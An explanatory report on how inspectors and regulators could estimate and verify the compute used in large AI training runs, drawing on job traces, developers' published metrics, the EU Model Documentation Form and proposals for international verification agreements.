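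The count of 903 is a minimum, since other jobs may have run vLLM without leaving a recognisable trace. Balamurugan and Bush didn't read users' job scripts, which might have identified many more, because they considered that an invasion of privacy.

Their result doesn't contradict the sorting of Acme's jobs, because they needed to know much more than the type of work. Their cluster also gave them fewer clues. Jobs on a single H100 or A100 made up 81% of the demand, so GPU counts could seldom distinguish one kind of job from another, and the cluster's many academic users didn't share a set of production divisions that could be used to sort jobs. A pre-training run on 1,000 GPUs would have stood out there too, but the scheduler still wouldn't have shown the model's size or the number format, and a compute estimate may need both.

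The missing details are usually in the job's source code and its runtime log. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes SchedMate, a system that reads both. A language model searches the code for the name of the job's model, the dataset and the training settings, which SchedMate uses to find similar past jobs. Another part reads the log while the job runs and picks out the loss and the time per step.

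In one example, SchedMate finds a GPT model with 12 layers of width 768, trained on the Pile for 80,000 steps with a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.001. Its layers have about 85 million parameters. If each batch held 256 passages of 2,048 tokens, the run would process 42 billion tokens and take about 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP. A few lines of configuration therefore contain much of the recipe and most of the information needed to calculate the compute.

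But those lines describe what the engineers planned, and up to half of the jobs in the older traces and Acme ended early. So Wang and colleagues' SchedMate averages how long similar jobs actually lasted instead of simply multiplying the planned steps by the time per step.

Wang and colleagues tested SchedMate on Mars, a trace of 500 language-model jobs with code and logs from a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. SchedMate's estimates of job length were off by less than 100% in 85.7% of cases, compared with 27.7% for a method that used only basic details such as the job's name and user. This standard is generous, because an estimate of six minutes for a ten-hour job is off by 99% and still counts as a success. Wang and colleagues note that errors just under 100% were especially common, so many of the successes were poor estimates.

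All the jobs in Mars used the same codebase, which probably made similar jobs easier to find. SchedMate might do worse in a cluster where every team writes its own software, though the basic details would presumably be less informative there too.

An inspector doesn't have to read a whole log. Shanghai AI Laboratory used OpenAI's GPT-4 to diagnose failed jobs, after a filter had removed routine lines, including the training metrics. The laboratory built the filter to shorten logs that could run to hundreds of megabytes, but it would also have withheld most of the loss curve from GPT-4, a competitor's model. An inspector who needed only the step times could ask for a filter that removed everything else.

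## What coarser records hide, and what they still prove

Developers and cluster operators filter most of their records before publishing them. They rescale curves, replace readings with averages, and delete or scramble names. Outsiders can often still estimate the compute because the calculation requires only a few numbers.

### What publishers take out

Wan and colleagues plot utilisation only relative to each run's lowest value, so a rival can't compare its own software's efficiency with ByteDance's. But anyone could recover a run's full curve from a single absolute value, for example if an engineer mentioned in a talk that utilisation had reached 40% in the final week.

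ByteDance also plots the loss of its ten-day job on a normalised scale that the caption doesn't define. If the engineers divided every value by the loss at the first step, an outsider who guessed the vocabulary size could recover the original loss values fairly well. A model with random weights gives each token in its vocabulary roughly the same probability, so its loss is close to the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, or 11.8 for 128,000 tokens. This method fails if the plot starts partway through training or the engineers scaled it some other way.

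Lablup keeps its raw data private, including the metrics, the retry records and the logs of excluded servers. *From Detection to Recovery* cites contracts and confidentiality, because the data contain "proprietary workload information". SK Telecom, Upstage, Lablup, Nvidia and the storage company VAST Data ran the cluster together. Upstage had already published its batch sizes and GPU layout, so the secrecy can't have been protecting those. Some partners may have cared more about records of how often the hardware failed.

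Lablup couldn't calculate utilisation because the training software hadn't logged tokens per second at each step. At Upstage's reported 7,200 tokens per second, each GPU would have delivered 518 TFLOP/s, or about 23% of the B200's BF16 peak of roughly 2,250 TFLOP/s. The run also used FP8, which has a higher peak, so a stricter calculation would give a lower percentage. Inspectors can't obtain a measurement that nobody took, so a rule that relies on throughput has to require logging before the run starts. Lablup describes this as a simple configuration change.

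Job traces hide people's identities. Acme's trace, for example, scrambles user names and omits job names. A new user code for every job would protect users better than a permanent one, but outsiders could no longer link a run's jobs by user, which would make its total GPU time much harder to add up.

### ByteDance's runs with utilisation withheld

ByteDance's three-month run shows how much one redaction costs an outsider. Wan and colleagues give the number of GPUs, the approximate length and the best effective training time, which is everything the hardware formula needs except peak speed and utilisation. They describe the chips only as Hopper GPUs with 80 GB of memory. Assuming the H100's BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s and a run of 90 days, the most the cluster could have done is

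9,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 7.78 × 10^6 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Multiplying this by a guess at average utilisation gives the run's compute. The table shows the same calculation for ByteDance's one-month mixture-of-experts run, counting the month as 30 days.

| Average utilisation | Dense run | Mixture-of-experts run |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.1 × 10^25 | 0.4 × 10^25 |
| 30% | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.7 × 10^25 |
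| 40% | 2.9 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

For the dense run, the usual utilisation range of 30–50% leaves total compute uncertain by a factor of only 1.7. The total would stay above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP unless utilisation averaged less than 14%, and even Beam's was 18%. But the outsider can't infer ByteDance's efficiency from this calculation, because they assumed the utilisation figure.

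Most of the other assumptions raise the estimate. ByteDance reports effective training time of "up to" 97%. It also says it used up to 1,200 machines with eight GPUs each, so some stages may have run on fewer than 9,600 GPUs.

The model formula gives another reason for caution. If the dense model had 70 billion parameters, 2.1–3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would mean training on 51 to 85 trillion tokens, more than the 45 trillion used for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On 15 trillion tokens, as for Llama 3 70B, the run would have needed only 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies utilisation of about 9%. Perhaps ByteDance had an enormous dataset, or the model was much larger than the "70+B" in the paper. Even a token count rounded to a single digit would help considerably in settling the question.

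The mixture-of-experts run is harder to place, since it would cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold at an average utilisation of about 42%. ByteDance rescaled the utilisation curve to hide its efficiency, but the curve still shows a 1.58-fold rise. If utilisation rose steadily, an average of 42% would mean starting at about 33% and finishing at about 51%. Meta's fastest configuration for Llama 3, a dense model, reached 43%, so the ByteDance run probably stayed below the threshold.

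Once a training run's chips and dates are public, disclosing its total compute also reveals its efficiency. If ByteDance had announced 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP for the dense run, anyone could have divided that by the chips' theoretical maximum of 7.2 × 10^25 and found that utilisation averaged 40%.

### A ladder of detail

The table lists the records a developer could hand over, from the least detailed to the most.

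| Record | What an inspector can check | What a competitor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| One total per run | Whether the declared compute is above a threshold | The amount of training text, if the model's size is public |
| GPU-hours per job | Whether the hardware could have done that much, or far more | Costs, and average efficiency if the total is known |
| Time of each restart | How much of the GPU time was idle | The cluster's reliability, and possibly when engineers stepped in |
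| Metrics for each step | How many tokens the run processed | Batch sizes, stages, learning rates and losses |
| Free-text logs | Which stretches of training led to the final model | Fixes, failed experiments and the reasons for them |

Publishing only the total training compute is safest for developers that keep their models' sizes secret. For Llama 3 405B, whose size is public, dividing 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by six times the parameter count gives 15.6 trillion tokens, the figure Meta disclosed. A developer that released the weights but wanted to hide the size of its dataset would have to round the total much more coarsely.

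GPU-hours set an upper limit on training compute. Meta's 30.84 million H100-hours could have supplied at most 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the declared total is physically possible, but so is one nearly three times as large. To narrow that range, an inspector needs to know how much of the time the GPUs were working and how fast they ran.

Restart times help with the first of these. They would have mattered most for OPT-175B, which may have lost nearly half its time. A list of stops and starts shows when the job wasn't running, but working out how much work the job repeated also requires the last step before each stop and the first step after it.

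Step-level metrics contain the token count, and a developer can remove much of the recipe from them before sharing them. Deleting the loss and learning-rate columns doesn't affect a compute estimate. Sharing only daily token totals hides still more. At 400 TFLOP/s per GPU and 90% effective training time, Llama 3's run would have processed about 210 billion tokens a day, reaching 15.6 trillion after 74 days. An inspector could check that rate against the hardware without seeing the number of steps. The inspector couldn't infer the batch size either, because doubling the batch roughly doubles the time per step and leaves the daily total almost unchanged.

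Daily totals would still reveal a long-context stage, because each token takes more arithmetic when passages are very long, so the number of tokens processed per day drops. A developer could hide this too by reporting weekly totals, unless the stage lasted several weeks.

Inspectors seldom need free-text logs to calculate compute. An exception is when engineers abandoned a run and restarted it from an old checkpoint. A note might then be the only evidence of which GPU-hours contributed to the released model, though inspectors would usually need just one sentence from the log.

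Coarse GPU counters such as power draw and temperature don't record the training recipe, but Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used them to distinguish ordinary training from other work with about 98% accuracy.

### What the EU asks for

Under the EU's rules on general-purpose models, developers report totals and describe their method in writing. They can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under its *Model Documentation Form*, the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, gets more exact figures than national authorities do.

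| Field | AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 100–500 billion |
| Training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure |
| Training time | Elapsed days and chip-days for each type of chip, to one significant figure | A range, such as 3–6 months |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Training energy | Two significant figures | Two significant figures |

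The AI Office's column contains the inputs for both compute formulas, so the office can check one field against another. The form's sample entries show how, although they only illustrate number formats and don't describe a single model. They include 400,000 A100-days and 200,000 H100-days, which could supply at most 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The sample for compute is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 86% of that maximum, a far higher share than any large training run achieves. The samples for parameters and tokens, 73 billion and 15 trillion, give only 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer that submitted these entries together would have to explain the discrepancies.

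Rounding partly hides how efficiently the GPUs ran. Llama 3 405B took 1.28 million H100-days, which the form would let Meta enter as 1 × 10^6. That entry could mean anything from 0.95 to 1.5 million H100-days. Given a total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the GPUs' average efficiency, including lost time, could then be between 30% and 47%. The true figure was about 35%.

National authorities could learn more than the form seems designed to reveal, because they receive the energy figure at full precision. At about 1,500 watts per H100, including the equipment around it, Meta's GPU-hours would have used roughly 46,000 megawatt-hours. Assuming 30–50% utilisation and 90% effective training time, an official who guessed the type of chip could estimate from that figure that training used between 3 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, while the compute field alone would show only 10^25.

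Even that entry is ambiguous. If developers round down, 10^25 means the model is at or above the threshold, but if they round to the nearest power of ten, the actual figure could be as low as 3.2 × 10^24.

The form has no fields for job lists, restart times or step-level metrics. As evidence for the compute total, the developer describes how it measured or estimated the figure. There are also fields for the stages and methods of training (up to 400 words recommended) and the reasons for key design choices (up to 200). Those answers describe the recipe in general terms but do little to confirm the total.

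Both authorities have to ask for the information. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, an online copy of that part of the code, each request must state its legal basis and cover only what is strictly necessary. Officials must protect trade secrets, and developers keep each version of the document for ten years after the model goes on the market. The code only encourages developers to publish any of it. The AI Office can also request additional information if it needs it for its work, and this might include some of the records behind a total. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

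### What treaty proposals ask for

Proposals for international agreements go much further, because they assume that governments might lie to one another. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs. Inspectors would track AI chips and verify how their owners used them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

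*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers declare almost everything: weights, training data, code, some intermediate results and information about hardware utilisation. These declarations would go into a computing cluster whose security both sides had checked, and only a small amount of information would come out, such as whether the run complied. Inspectors wouldn't normally read the declarations themselves.

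Inspectors would need far less information to enforce a simpler rule, such as a limit on how many chips a company or country may own. They would have to know where the chips are but not what they compute. Baker and colleagues consider chip ownership much less sensitive than chip use, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

For rules about use, one of their methods converts declared compute into chip-hours:

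chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

The inspector assumes a high utilisation so that an efficient developer can't hide extra work in the time it saves. Baker and colleagues note that training runs commonly achieve around 50%. At that rate, Llama 3 405B would need only 21.3 million of Meta's 30.84 million H100-hours, leaving 9.5 million. That is enough for a second run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the EU's threshold. An honest developer would therefore look as if it might be hiding a large model, because its GPUs ran at a lower utilisation than the inspector assumed.

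Meta's reported speed of 400 TFLOP/s and 90% effective training time remove most of the suspicion. With those figures, the declared compute accounts for 29.3 million hours, and later tuning could easily have used the remaining 1.5 million. The inspector would still have to verify both figures, and ByteDance withholds this kind of efficiency data.

Baker and colleagues recognise the risk of false alarms. They suggest basing the assumed utilisation on what developers achieve in practice, or helping a slower developer improve and paying whoever shares the know-how. The second option would mean sharing part of the training recipe as a result of an inspection, though they expect the possible gains to be limited.

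A brief look at detailed records can also make coarse ones more useful later. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector could read a developer's code once while measuring the chips' power draw, then monitor only the power and ask questions if the pattern changed. The developer would expose its code briefly instead of throughout the run, but would presumably need another inspection after any substantial software change.

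### The case for secrecy, and the reply

Developers have good reasons to resist releasing detailed records. Weights and algorithms are valuable, and every extra copy gives thieves another chance to steal them. Scher and Thiergart expect that in some futures governments would guard this information as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. Contracts may also prevent a developer from releasing a partner's data, as Lablup found. Baker and colleagues also warn, more broadly, that unrestrained verification could slow innovation and concentrate information and power in whoever runs it.

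Nobody can check a compute total without supporting records. An inspector who has only the parameter and token counts can repeat the developer's multiplication but can't tell whether the token count is true. GPU-hours from an independent source would make a false count riskier, because the declared compute would have to be consistent with the hardware's speed and running time.

Supporting detail also helps readers catch honest mistakes. For example, they can spot the wrong percentage in Meta's failure table because Meta printed the counts. Lablup says its published statistics are enough to reproduce its analyses, but without the raw readings, outsiders can't find out why its figures for loading data after a restart are inconsistent.

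Detailed records matter less when a run is far from any threshold. If the hardware could supply at most 2 × 10^24 FLOP, an inspector has little reason to ask about utilisation, let alone learning rates. Detail matters most in cases like ByteDance's mixture-of-experts run, where a plausible change in one undisclosed number moves the total across the threshold. A regulator could therefore start with chip counts and dates, and request more only if it is still unclear whether the run crossed the threshold.

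Owners can give inspectors access to records without handing over a copy. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read power-meter logs on site under the owner's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do with their instruments. They also describe letting employees check their company's declarations about their own work, on a computer whose screen neither the company nor the inspector can see. The inspector would take away only a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, to confirm that the employee had seen the same declaration.

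A developer could also give a regulator a hash of each day's training log as the run progressed, and keep the logs themselves private until a question arose. A matching hash would then show that nobody had edited the log since the regulator received the hash, although it couldn't show that the original entries were true.
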